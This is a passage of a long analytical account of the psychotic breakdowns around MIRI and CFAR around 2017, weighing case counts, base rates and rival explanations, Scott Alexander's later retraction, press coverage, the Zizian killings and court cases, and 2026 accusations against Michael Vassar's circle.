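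It is also unclear why so few people in similar circumstances became ill. Sabien doubted that more than 5 percent of people who know about the possibility of an AI creating a hell ever worry that they might cause it themselves. Another reader was sure that Taylor's working conditions would not have harmed them, and asked how many curious graduate students would suffer as she had. Taylor guessed 30 percent, and expected others to have milder problems, such as slowly becoming less productive. She had thought of herself as fairly resilient before she joined MIRI, but later suspected that her family history and scrupulosity had made her more vulnerable.

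One commenter asked why anyone should look for a cause in the environment if Vassar's friends might simply be prone to psychosis. Taylor replied that vulnerability and circumstances can combine to cause a breakdown. A ridiculous assignment from a boss can contribute to one employee's breakdown even if such assignments are common and most employees cope. This is a good answer to the claim that her surroundings did not matter, but it does not show how much they mattered. Another reader suggested that MIRI could find out by surveying its researchers anonymously.

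## Counting the cases, and Scott Alexander's change of view in 2022

Without such a survey, the only counts come from people in the dispute, who each listed the cases they knew about. Both explanations assume that unusually many people around MIRI and CFAR became psychotic within a few years, and there is much less to explain if the number was ordinary.

### Who counted whom

- **Taylor** counted five people: herself, at least three others who entered psychiatric institutions, and a man who went to jail after a crisis. In the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she dated four of the five crises to 2017 and the fifth to some time between 2017 and 2019.
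- **Taylor again**, in December 2021, knew of two former MIRI employees who had become ill without talking much with Vassar or LaSota. With her own case, that makes three former employees.
- **PhoenixFriend** claimed that at least four people who had worked in some capacity with MIRI or CFAR had psychotic episodes without having listened to Vassar's "pitch about societal corruption".
- **Eli Tyre** knew of no psychotic episode in anyone who had ever been on CFAR's staff, and did not know whom PhoenixFriend meant.

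Tyre and PhoenixFriend could both be right if the four were contractors, volunteers or MIRI employees. But nobody else in the discussion confirmed PhoenixFriend's cases, and one reader said they would be "betting on skeptical" until someone did.

Adding the lists would probably count some people twice. PhoenixFriend named nobody, so some of the four may also be on Taylor's list. Taylor cannot be one of the four, because she had talked with Vassar at length. The man who went to jail probably isn't either, since he had argued with Vassar and had delusions centered on him. That leaves at most three people who could be on both lists. If PhoenixFriend was right and both minimums are exact, the two lists cover between six and nine people. Salamon also mentioned someone who had entered an institution in CFAR's early years, but that was before the period in dispute.

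Taylor acknowledged that she had heard about the cases through her friends, so her list overrepresented transgender people and people who talked with Vassar. This weakens Alexander's point that most of the people on the list had some connection with Vassar or LaSota, because a list compiled by a friend of Vassar's would tend to look like that even if Vassar had never harmed anyone.

People also hide psychosis, so all the lists may be missing cases. One commenter was one step away from Taylor in the social network in October 2017, but did not learn that she had been ill until she published her essay four years later. This commenter had only ever heard about psychotic episodes that had made the news.

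### How many cases to expect

Readers disagreed about whether the number of cases was high. One passed on the view that four was low compared with the rate in the general population. A computer scientist in their early thirties found this absurd. In years of academic life they had known many people with depression or anxiety, but had never heard of anyone they knew becoming psychotic.

Others answered that graduate students hide psychosis too. The computer scientist replied that this missed the point, because they were comparing what they had heard about each group, and they had heard of roughly ten times as much psychosis among rationalists. The difference could still come from how news spreads. Rationalists form a large network in which people talk about one another a great deal, so someone several steps away may hear about a breakdown years later, while a graduate student may hear only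 about a few close colleagues. The computer scientist suggested checking whether Bay Area rationalists also seemed to have unusually high rates of other things people gossip about, such as plastic surgery, but nobody in the discussion did so.

Pooled estimates from population studies are about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, we would expect 0.12 cases over three years in a circle of 150 people, which is about enough for the staff of both organizations and their close friends. In a circle of 1,000, we would expect 0.81.

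This rate is an average over a wide range of ages, and first episodes are most common in young adults. Taylor thought the people on her list were between 15 and 35. She also cited a figure of about 3 percent for the share of people who have a psychotic episode at some point in life. If all of that risk fell within those 20 years, it would come to 0.15 percent a year, or 150 cases per 100,000 people.

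| People in the circle | Yearly rate per 100,000 | Expected cases in three years | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 27 | 0.12 | 1 in 5 million |
| 150 | 150 | 0.68 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 0.81 | 1 in 700 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 4.5 | about 1 in 2 |

The last column assumes that one person's illness does not affect another's chances. Taylor's five cases are almost impossible as a coincidence at the rate in the first row and ordinary at the rate in the last. The right rate is probably somewhere in between, because the first is too low for a group made up mostly of young adults and the last is too high for a list of people who went to a hospital or to jail. Many people who have a brief or mild episode at some point in life never go to either.

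The circle should include everyone whom Taylor would have counted if they had become ill. If it includes the man who went to jail, it must also include other people whose only tie was attending CFAR events. CFAR gained 442 new alumni in 2016 and 2017 alone. Someone who limits the circle to staff and close friends can't also count every alumnus who had a breakdown.

Drug use would raise the expected number further. For example, if half the people in a circle took drugs that tripled their risk, the circle would have twice as many cases as the table shows. Nobody published figures on how many people around MIRI and CFAR used psychedelics or cannabis, or how often, so the size of the real correction is unknown.

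The choice of years also matters. Four of Taylor's five cases happened in 2017, but the readers who discussed the cluster chose the period after they knew when the cases had occurred. The worst of 15 years in a community's history will have more illness than the average rate predicts, so the cluster is weaker evidence that something went wrong in 2017 than it seems.

One commenter had lived in student cooperatives for three years, with 14 residents in the first year and 35 in each of the next two, and had seen three people become psychotic. The expected number was about 0.02 at 27 cases per 100,000, and 0.13 at the higher rate. The residents were not rationalists, and drugs had contributed to two of the three cases. So a cluster can form among young people living together even when no AI institute or charismatic critic is involved. But people who have seen a cluster are more likely to describe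 their experience in a discussion about psychosis than people who haven't, so the example does not show how common such clusters are.

The three former MIRI employees are harder to dismiss as chance. Taylor compared them with the lifetime figure of 3 percent and concluded that MIRI would have needed 100 employees to match the general population. That comparison is too favorable to MIRI, because it compares a few years of illness with a lifetime of risk. Even at the higher yearly rate, 100 employees would be expected to have only 0.45 cases in three years, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 90. This is probably the best numerical evidence that something unusual happened, but it depends on only three people, and on Taylor's word for two of them.

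### Why an excess would not settle the cause

An unusually high number of cases would show that the people around MIRI and CFAR differed from other people in some way, but not why. They might have been more vulnerable before they arrived.

A commenter on Taylor's second post doubted her explanation and pointed out that psychiatric conditions tend to occur together. The commenter thought autism and ADHD were more common among rationalists than elsewhere, and that MIRI had probably not caused either. A community that attracts people with these conditions will probably have more psychosis too, regardless of how it affects them.

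The same applies to Vassar if, as Davis suggested, he chose friends who were more prone to psychosis than most people. Taylor added that Vassar often talked with people who were already "not ok" in important ways. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people in a community of 1,000 have ten times the normal risk of psychosis, and that 25 of Vassar's 50 friends in the community are among them. His friends would then become psychotic at more than three times the rate of everyone else, even if he had no effect on them.

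One participant in the 2021 discussion described something close to this. While ill with a fever and coming off an antidepressant, the participant read accusations against MIRI online and had a breakdown, feeling betrayed by a community whose members they had never spoken to. The participant came into contact with Vassar more than a year later. They worked with him on an unsuccessful political project in New York and became irritable and misanthropic. They blamed him for some of this "mental damage", but thought most of the harm had other causes, and they later recovered. Someone who knew only that this person had been close to Vassar and had suffered a breakdown might easily have assumed that the breakdown came second.

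Drug use is another difficulty, because it could have caused illness both in people who were close to Vassar and in people who were not. Taylor wrote that several people around her had advocated psychedelics. If friends with the same habits become ill, an observer could attribute the illnesses to whichever well-known person or organization most of them have in common, and this group had several in common.

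Even a shared delusion does not prove that one person influenced another. When Bruylant wrote that he had believed Vassar was God, another participant recalled having the same thought on a drug trip earlier in 2017 and telling a couple of people about it. A reader asked whether Bruylant could have picked up the idea from those conversations. The participant said some of the same people might have been involved, but guessed that the idea had not spread that way. Many people in the group considered Vassar unusually insightful at the time, so two of them could have had the idea separately.

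### Regressions and causal networks

Taylor and the doubtful commenter also argued about what kind of reasoning could separate these causes. Taylor thought the commenter was using something like a regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is associated with an outcome. Here it would compare the rate of psychosis among people who had worked at MIRI, people who knew Vassar, people in both groups and people in neither. If nearly all the excess cases were among people who knew Vassar, someone using this method would put the blame on him and little or none on MIRI.

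Taylor objected that her friendship with Vassar was partly a result of her job. She said she had listened to him more because she was at MIRI and what he pointed out about it matched what she saw, while other people around her were less helpful. If so, MIRI could have contributed to her illness by making her receptive to Vassar, but the regression would attribute that contribution to him. The commenter largely agreed, and said a major flaw of simple regressions is that they can treat a consequence as a cause. They thought this also made Vassar look worse than he was, because he attracted people who were critical of MIRI and prone to psychosis.

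Taylor preferred a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities showing how strongly each cause influences each effect. One path in such a diagram could run from secrecy at MIRI to distrust, then to conversations with Vassar, and then to drugs or fear. Another could begin with the first signs of illness, which make someone suspicious of an employer and therefore more interested in the employer's critics. Both paths end with a sick person who knows Vassar and distrusts MIRI, but more openness at MIRI might have kept the person well on the first path and would not have prevented the illness on the second.

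The weakness of Taylor's approach is that someone has to decide where the arrows in the causal diagram go. She argued, correctly, that she could draw a more detailed diagram than an outsider because she had lived through the events. But she would be drawing it from memories of a period that ended in psychosis, and she had a strong interest in the result. The commenter was wary of such accounts because nobody observes causation directly, and a person can tell a specific and convincing story about how something caused an outcome when it had no effect.

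Another participant, who had talked at length with Taylor and others who had become ill, thought statistics were the wrong tool. If nearly every large organization damages its employees, comparing organizations will not reveal the damage, because there is no healthy group to compare them with. The participant thought people should instead reason carefully about how the harm happens. This is a fair warning against concluding that MIRI was harmless because it was no worse than other workplaces. But it is a poor reason to stop counting cases, because most workplaces do not have several employees become psychotic within a few years, and a comparison could reveal it if MIRI did.

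### Cases that could separate the explanations

The most useful cases would be people who experienced one suspected cause without the others. Someone who became psychotic while working at MIRI, with hardly any contact with Vassar's circle, no drug use and no earlier illness, would be good evidence for the institutional explanation. The two former MIRI employees Taylor described come closest. Judging how much their cases should count would require knowing what drugs they had taken, how they had been sleeping, whether they had been ill before and how long after leaving MIRI they became ill. PhoenixFriend's four cases would be even more useful if someone confirmed them, because by definition those people had not been persuaded by Vassar.

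The best evidence for the outside-influence explanation would be illness among friends of Vassar's who had no ties to MIRI or CFAR and did not spend their lives worrying about AI. One commenter made an informal comparison of this kind, writing that people who had not grown up expecting to go to college seemed to have no trouble with Vassar and saw him as "just a guy with an interesting perspective". This suggests that his effect depended on what his listeners already believed or feared. But the commenter had not known any such people before 2020, so these people had met Vassar after the cluster, perhaps in a calmer setting.

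Assessing the role of drugs and sleep loss also requires a comparison group. If young people elsewhere in the Bay Area who took psychedelics as often became psychotic at the same rate, there would be little reason to attribute the cases to either MIRI or Vassar.

People who stayed well matter as much to the count as those who became ill. An investigator could ask everyone who was close to Vassar, and everyone who worked at MIRI or CFAR, between 2015 and 2019 about their health, drug use and earlier episodes. The order of events would be especially important. If most of those who became ill had symptoms before they met Vassar, that would favor selection. If they had been stable for years and became ill soon after he or his friends persuaded them to take drugs, that would count heavily against him.

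### Alexander's later comment

Alexander had begun to collect some of this information. In October 2021 he told Taylor he was trying to work out what had happened in the individual cases and might have many questions for her, and she agreed to answer by email. He also publicly asked people to email him details they considered too private to post. Bruylant had written a detailed document about his own case but shared it only with selected people. Anyone investigating the cluster could therefore learn things that readers of the public discussion could not.

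Alexander had already softened his claim about Taylor's illness by December 2021, and he went further in another comment in 2022. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion about LaSota gave their impression of that comment. They wrote that Alexander had once thought it worth taking seriously that interacting with Vassar can cause psychosis, but had "later decided this was mostly correlation not causation" and had apologized to both Vassar and Taylor.

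On this description, Alexander withdrew his original central claim, that Vassar's circle had produced most of the breakdowns, but still accepted a correlation, meaning that people who knew Vassar became ill more often than others, or at least appeared to. The word "mostly" also allows for some harm. The summary does not mention the narrower criticisms, such as Vassar's advice to take drugs, so it gives no reason to think Alexander had come to approve of that advice.

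Participants in the same discussion asked for a fuller explanation. They said Alexander had withdrawn "some of his critiques" and asked which ones remained, what evidence had changed his mind, and why he and the community had believed the original charge. They conceded that privacy probably prevented a complete answer. If the community had reflexively made Vassar a scapegoat, they wanted to understand how that had happened, and if he still had harmful effects on people, they wanted someone to investigate those too.

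The change of view matters because Alexander was the best-known advocate of the outside-influence explanation, had trained as a psychiatrist and had reason to defend what he had said. People seldom apologize for a serious public accusation unless they have learned something that counts against it. But he had made the original charge without hard evidence for all of it, and outsiders could not check his evidence for withdrawing it either. His authority is therefore no better a reason to accept the withdrawal than it was to accept the charge. The independent arguments for selection, including Davis's testimony and the bias in Taylor's list, are better reasons to accept his later view.

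The withdrawal also gives little support to the institutional explanation. If people prone to psychosis were drawn to Vassar, they may have been drawn to MIRI and CFAR for similar reasons, since all three offered intense conversation, unusual ideas and a chance to influence the world's future. Anyone who attributes Vassar's apparent effect to selection needs a separate argument for rejecting that explanation for MIRI.

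Many people who read the accusation probably never learned that Alexander had changed his mind. In June 2026, his original comment still ended with the 2021 update from his talk with Vassar and did not mention the later apology. One reader had warned him in 2021 that people who had already read the comment would not see an update at the bottom. Alexander also keeps a public list of serious errors, *Mistakes*, but its entries for 2021 to 2023 do not mention Vassar or Taylor. This is weak evidence of how he regarded the matter, because the list covers his blog posts and he made the accusation in a forum comment.

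## Press reports, killings and new accusations, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023 the dispute stayed mostly on LessWrong. On 7 March 2023, Bloomberg published a long article about the Bay Area's rationalists and effective altruists, and used Taylor's breakdown as an example of what fear of AI could do to people. Killings linked to associates of Ziz LaSota later drew far more reporters, and Vassar faced new accusations in a 2026 post. Each time, people used the 2017 breakdowns to explain the later events, or the reverse.

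### Bloomberg on Taylor and the people around her

Eight women described sexual harassment and abuse to Bloomberg, and much of the article was about their accounts, which do not bear on the causes of the breakdowns. Bloomberg based Taylor's story on what she had published in 2021. It reported that her job had sometimes involved imagining an AI torturing people, and that she and her colleagues thought they "might make God" or destroy everything. It also mentioned that she had taken psychedelics, and quoted her view that the idea of being the devil "naturally followed from my day-to-day social environment".

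Bloomberg wrote that Taylor had spent three weeks in hospital, but she had described one to two weeks there and two more in a halfway house. It called her a MIRI employee, though she had left months before she became ill. The torture scenarios were one of the weaker parts of her explanation, and she considered the secrecy a bigger problem. Someone who knew only Bloomberg's version could easily conclude that frightening research at MIRI had driven her mad while she worked there.

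Bloomberg added that her experience was not an isolated incident. It described rationalists who gathered around MIRI and CFAR employees, "debugged" one another at parties in a confrontational way, took psychedelics and tried "jailbreaking" their minds. In 2021 Alexander had used "jailbreak" for what Vassar's friends did, while arguing that MIRI and CFAR were not to blame. Bloomberg applied the term to the people around MIRI and CFAR and did not name Vassar, so a detail that had supported the outside-influence explanation now seemed to support the institutional one.

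The interviews did add some testimony. Qiaochu Yuan began spending time with rationalists in 2013, as a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. Once he took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, he dropped out, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from old friends who were not devoting their lives to preventing it. He said you can get people to do "all sorts of crazy stuff" by convincing them it will help prevent the end of the world. Taylor had also written of growing distant from old friends, so Yuan's account makes that part of hers more credible. But he was describing changes in how he lived rather than an illness.

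Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that when high-status people called AI risk vital, others deferred to them and felt drawn to agree because it put them in "the cool kids group". PhoenixFriend had written something similar about CFAR's staff and AI timelines, but Hesketh-Rowe was talking about effective altruism. She also had some reason to point out faults in other groups, since by 2023 she was chief operating officer of Leverage Research, which many rationalists had called worse than MIRI and CFAR.

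### The objections to the article

Many readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, thought Bloomberg had been unfair. A commenter with first-hand experience of the Bay Area complained that Bloomberg gave no dates for most of the incidents, which made events from many years earlier seem ongoing. The commenter also objected that Bloomberg had left out the consequences for the accused. Brent Dill, for example, was banned from the commenter's group house, and Vassar was banned from meetups of Alexander's readers.

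The commenter also wrote that they knew of no MIRI researcher who had had a psychotic break in about a decade. Another reader replied that Bloomberg had clearly dated Taylor's episode to 2017, and that in December 2021 she had mentioned two more former employees who became psychotic "in the past few years". Someone else thought it mattered that these people were former employees, since MIRI was presumably no longer a major part of their lives.

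If all three became ill after they left, the commenter's statement could be literally true. It would still mislead anyone who took it to mean that MIRI had nothing to do with a psychotic episode after about 2013. Leaving a job does not immediately end its effects, and Taylor's explanation is about fears she took with her. But the longer the gap between leaving and falling ill, the more time there was for other causes to play a part. Nobody in the discussion said how long the gap was for the other two.

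The objection about bans was correct but did little to explain what caused the harm. A ban shows that an organizer thought someone was a risk or wanted to avoid trouble. One commenter who was satisfied with the community's distance from Vassar admitted that they had not investigated the accusations and did not trust them very much.

Some readers cited a 2015 essay by Alexander on how lists of examples mislead. In a country of more than a billion people, a journalist can find enough robbers for any story even if robbery is rarer there than anywhere else, so the examples don't show how common it is. Critics replied that a community with high ambitions should not be content to be average, and that many victims never come forward. Those replies are about abuse, and the organizations should act on each case of abuse whatever the rate. The rate matters a great deal for the breakdowns, but Bloomberg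 gave no count that could establish it.

Readers also argued about whether to exclude Vassar. One reasoned that if he persuades people that their employer is corrupt, their mental health will suffer, but that a community devoted to the truth should not ostracize people for saying uncomfortable true things. Another said they would feel no shame in excluding anyone who triggered psychotic breaks, even by accident. People on both sides still quoted what Alexander had written in 2021, although he had since changed his mind.

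A reader who posted excerpts from the article had predicted that LessWrong would respond with "minimization and denial". A participant who had banned Dill from the site pointed out that LessWrong had taken Taylor's essay seriously at the time. The participant had also read a draft of one of her earlier posts and encouraged her to publish it there. This is evidence against the claim that LessWrong tried to silence her, but it does not show whether people at MIRI had tried to do so four years earlier.

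### Ziz LaSota's group and the 2019 protest

Reporters call LaSota's associates the Zizians, but the associates do not use the name or consider themselves a group with a leader. On her blog, LaSota developed a theory that the two hemispheres of the brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. She and her friends combined this theory with anarchism and strict veganism. They concluded that most people, including those at MIRI and CFAR, were complicit in great evil.

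In November 2019, LaSota and three others, wearing robes and masks, blocked the exit of a camp north of San Francisco where CFAR was holding its alumni reunion. They accused MIRI and CFAR of corruption and of discriminating against transgender women. Armed police came, partly because of a false report of a gun, and arrested all four. The protesters saw the arrests as further proof of their accusations. Many people at the reunion experienced the protest as a frightening attack by former acquaintances.

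The protest is good evidence that LaSota had broken completely with CFAR by 2019, but weak evidence about why people had become psychotic two years earlier.

### The killings and the court cases

Six people have died in events linked to the group, three in 2022 and three in 2025. Two of the six were associates of LaSota. Prosecutors in California charged two associates over the confrontation in Vallejo in November 2022, and another man over the killing of the landlord in January 2025. Police arrested LaSota in Maryland in February 2025 on charges that included trespassing and weapons offenses. None of those charges was for a killing.

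In June 2026 a Pennsylvania prosecutor announced charges against the daughter of the couple killed in the state in December 2022. Ramer reports in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that the authorities do not believe she acted alone.

The Vermont case has moved slowly. Teresa Youngblut is accused of killing the Border Patrol agent who had stopped the car she was driving, and could face the death penalty if convicted. On 28 September 2026 the court held its first hearing in more than a year. Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that Judge Christina Reiss was worried about how slowly the government was sharing its evidence with the defense. She decided to hold regular hearings to keep the case moving, and set the next for 23 November.

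The defense disputes part of the government's account of the events before the killing. In a motion filed in July, Youngblut's lawyers wrote that agents were trying to detain her and her German companion for "alien smuggling", and that the agents knew his visa was valid (Elder-Connors, 2026, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting of Border*).

The charges are accusations, and the jury in a murder trial decides who did what, not which ideas or friendships led to the killing. A capital case could reveal more about those influences than most trials, because a federal jury that convicts someone of a crime carrying the death penalty then hears evidence about the person's life and mental state before deciding on the sentence. The lawyers might present testimony at that stage about how the group influenced its members. But that testimony would mostly be about the years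 before 2025, and Youngblut was not one of the people in Taylor's account.

### An extreme version of MIRI's ideas, or a rejected splinter group

Critics of the rationalists have taken the killings as a sign that the ideas of MIRI and CFAR can lead to violence. LaSota's ideas were connected to theirs in at least two ways. LaSota shared MIRI's belief that AI might soon determine the future of the world, and that a few people could affect the outcome. CFAR's internal double crux exercise treated the mind as having conflicting parts, and LaSota's theory of the hemispheres took that idea much further.

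She also drew on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. Researchers at MIRI were interested in agents that can predict one another. If a blackmailer can predict that you will never pay, he has no reason to threaten you, so a firm policy of refusing can protect you. LaSota and her friends treated something like this as a rule for life, and thought that people should never give in to those who wronged them. But the group dropped a condition the argument depends on, which is that the other side can predict the refusal. A landlord or a police officer usually can't, and then refusing to back down may only make a conflict more violent.

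The opposite view is that the Zizians were a splinter group that the community had rejected. CFAR had not employed LaSota, and her associates had protested against CFAR years before the killings. Their anarchism and moral theory about the brain did not come from MIRI. Hundreds of people attended CFAR's programs and only a handful joined LaSota, so what they learned there was clearly not enough to make someone join her, let alone kill.

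These views are compatible. A splinter group usually takes many of its beliefs from the group it left, and rejection can make it more extreme by cutting its members off from anyone who would argue with them. The Zizians also took risks of their own. LaSota and a friend experimented with keeping one half of the brain asleep while the other stayed awake, as dolphins do. People who try this are likely to lose a lot of sleep, which could make them ill whether or not MIRI, CFAR or Vassar had influenced them.

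The killings are weak evidence for either explanation of the 2017 breakdowns. The earliest took place five years later, when the group had long been living apart from CFAR. They also differ in kind from what Taylor described, since violence doesn't show that someone is psychotic, and most people with psychosis never seriously hurt anyone. But some people did take MIRI's picture of the future as a reason to abandon ordinary moral limits, so such ideas are not harmless in every setting.

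Alexander suggested in 2021 that LaSota's group was an offshoot of Vassar's circle. If so, the killings are also relevant to the outside-influence explanation. A 2026 post developed this idea further.

### The new accusations against Vassar's circle

In April 2026, LessWrong users debated a post by a longtime member of the community, which also appeared on the EA Forum. The author, who considered Olivia Schaefer part of Vassar's circle, accused them both of deliberately putting psychological pressure on people who opposed them, and said this regularly led to mental health crises. The author described Vassar as drawing people in by being interesting, then threatening or trying to destabilize those who challenged him.

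The author wrote that in 2017 they became worried about the people around Vassar, who seemed "hollowed out" and less able to think flexibly. They raised this with Vassar, who would not discuss it. When they tried to warn others, a senior member of the community told them that things tended to go wrong for people who opposed Vassar. They felt what they called strange pressure and eventually had a psychotic break. They were living with Schaefer during those months, and wrote that she described what she was doing as "roleplaying an unfriendly AI" that was trying to take over the author's brain.

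One of the accounts from the 2021 discussion contains nearly the same phrase, about a woman who later joined Vassar's circle. The two accounts probably describe the same case, so adding the new one to the earlier lists without checking could count it twice. The post does change its author's explanation of the breakdown. They wrote that they "now again" believed someone had given them LSD without their knowledge, so they had stopped believing it for a time. They did not say why they changed their mind.

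The author counted the people in their own network who they thought had been harmed. The list included the author, at least two others who had become psychotic, and two previously stable people who had become "profoundly unhinged" without being psychotic. A reader asked how much of this the author blamed on Vassar and how much on Schaefer. This matters because illness caused by a friend of Vassar's supports the charge against his circle but not necessarily against him.

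Much of the rest of the post was secondhand. The author wrote it partly because a friend had recently been in a very bad state after contact with Vassar, but conceded that they did not have "ground truth" on what had happened. They also wrote that some people had come under unexpected pressure to take LSD in sessions with Vassar. If witnesses confirmed this, it would strongly support Alexander's original theory, but the post does not present it as something its author saw. Zack Davis, who talked with Vassar for years, had always been able to refuse the drugs Vassar recommended.

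The author based the link to the killings on LaSota's account, quoted in the post, of a conversation in which Vassar and a friend of his argued with her for eight hours, with the friend shouting for much of it. She wrote that Vassar offered her a loan if she would sign what he called a "personhood contract", and that she refused. The author thought that LaSota's group became capable of murder only after this conversation. But that sequence does not show that the conversation caused the change, and by her own account LaSota resisted Vassar and rejected his ideas. If her account is accurate, it is better evidence of how Vassar treated someone he disagreed with than of his influence on her group.

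The post also includes a Twitter remark by Yudkowsky, who wrote that when Vassar and his friends tried to have several people yell at him at once, he found it funny and did not feel pressured. This firsthand account fits Salamon's earlier complaint that Vassar yelled too much, and it shows that Vassar could be aggressive in arguments. Yudkowsky was a famous founder, though, and the same treatment might badly frighten a younger person who depended on the group for friends and work.

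### How readers answered the post

Several readers wanted to know what Vassar had done. One asked why the author gave fragments of other people's stories when they could describe their own dealings with him in detail. Someone defending this choice replied that one bad experience from each of five people suggests a pattern, while five from one person may only mean that two people do not get along. That is right if the five people's reports are independent. Two readers raised the problem of selection again. One thought Vassar sought out people already in crisis, and the other suggested that he attracted conspiratorial people who were easily pushed into a meltdown.

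Someone proposed that readers list each incident in a spreadsheet, estimate how much more likely it would be if the accusation were true than if it were false, and multiply the results. Five incidents that are each twice as likely if the accusation is true would multiply the odds by 32. But if all five reports go back to one event, they should multiply the odds only by 2. The stories about Vassar have passed between the same few dozen people for almost ten years, and the 2026 post probably repeats at least one case from 2021, so counting each retelling separately would overstate the evidence.

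The author conceded that many of the people quoted "ended up looking kinda insane", but attributed this to a deliberate strategy to discredit anyone who might speak up. People who have been mistreated may well sound confused or frightened, so readers shouldn't dismiss them for that alone. But this explanation makes the accusation very hard to test, because both clear and incoherent testimony would support it. The author's evidence that the strategy was deliberate was a conversation in which Dill explained it, and Dill was not speaking for Vassar.

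A person who had lived with Schaefer for a few months in 2024 gave a more measured account. They had found it somewhat destabilizing and thought it was a bad idea to take her view of things very seriously for months. But they said it had not helped that people, including Schaefer herself, described her as a dangerous cult leader who could distort reality. Believing this, they said, could make even a silly joke stick in your mind and "drive you crazy". They preferred to call her abrasive. Another commenter said their friends had removed Schaefer from their circle and still met people who said she had hurt them.

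These comments are first-hand, but they are about Schaefer and the years around 2024, so they provide little evidence about what Vassar did in 2017. The former housemate's remark about reputation is more useful, because it suggests that warnings can themselves do harm. If people near MIRI and CFAR in 2017 believed that certain individuals could break their minds by talking to them, the belief may have frightened vulnerable people more than the conversations did.

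Others described how Vassar's reputation affected how people responded to criticism. One commenter had shared an article accusing researchers of dishonesty, and rationalists had dismissed it and told the commenter to stop talking to Vassar. The commenter at first said that Vassar had nothing to do with it, then checked the chat logs and found that they had brought him up themselves. The correction weakens the example. It also shows how easily someone can misremember a conversation, and nearly all the testimony about 2017 lacks a written record to check it against.

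Readers disagreed about whether the danger had passed. Someone who had lived in Berkeley since 2022 had never seen the aggressive psychological practices or met the people involved, and thought the community had exiled them. The author replied that Vassar's circle chose its targets carefully and avoided people with good social instincts. Staff of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the Berkeley venue Lighthaven, said they had not invited Vassar to their own events since about 2021. Groups that rent the venue decide for themselves whom to admit. One commenter who met Vassar at an after-party there in 2025 found him neither very insightful nor manipulative.

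If breakdowns did become rarer after the community excluded Vassar, the decline would not favor the outside-influence explanation over the other, because several other things changed within the same few years. CFAR ran hardly any public programs for some time after the pandemic began, and MIRI gave up its main secret project in 2020. People who were in their twenties in 2017 also passed the ages at which first episodes are most common.

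### Vassar's influence on MIRI and CFAR

The 2026 post did not put all the blame on outsiders. It argued that Vassar had strongly shaped MIRI's early culture when he led its predecessor, and that some of the community's habits still came from him. It quoted Salamon as calling Vassar her "architect". If this is right, the two explanations overlap more than people assumed in 2021, because some of what Taylor disliked about the institutions could have started with Vassar, whom Alexander blamed instead. However, the post does not trace any particular practice to him, and the secrecy that troubled Taylor came years after he had stopped being president.

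The author also thought CFAR's conflicts came from people changing one another's minds without clear permission. Salamon had since adopted a principle that people at CFAR should let themselves "be changed deeply" by anyone they deeply change, which addresses the one-sided questioning she had admitted to in 2021. The author did not think this went far enough, and wanted a rule against changing people without their informed consent, especially in ways they do not notice.

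Such a rule would come closer to the ethics of therapy, but consent is hard to judge when someone hopes for a job or believes the future of the world is at stake. Salamon's principle is even harder to enforce, because nobody can easily check whether a teacher has been open to change. Her 2021 promise to limit debugging by superiors was more modest, and colleagues could see whether she kept it.
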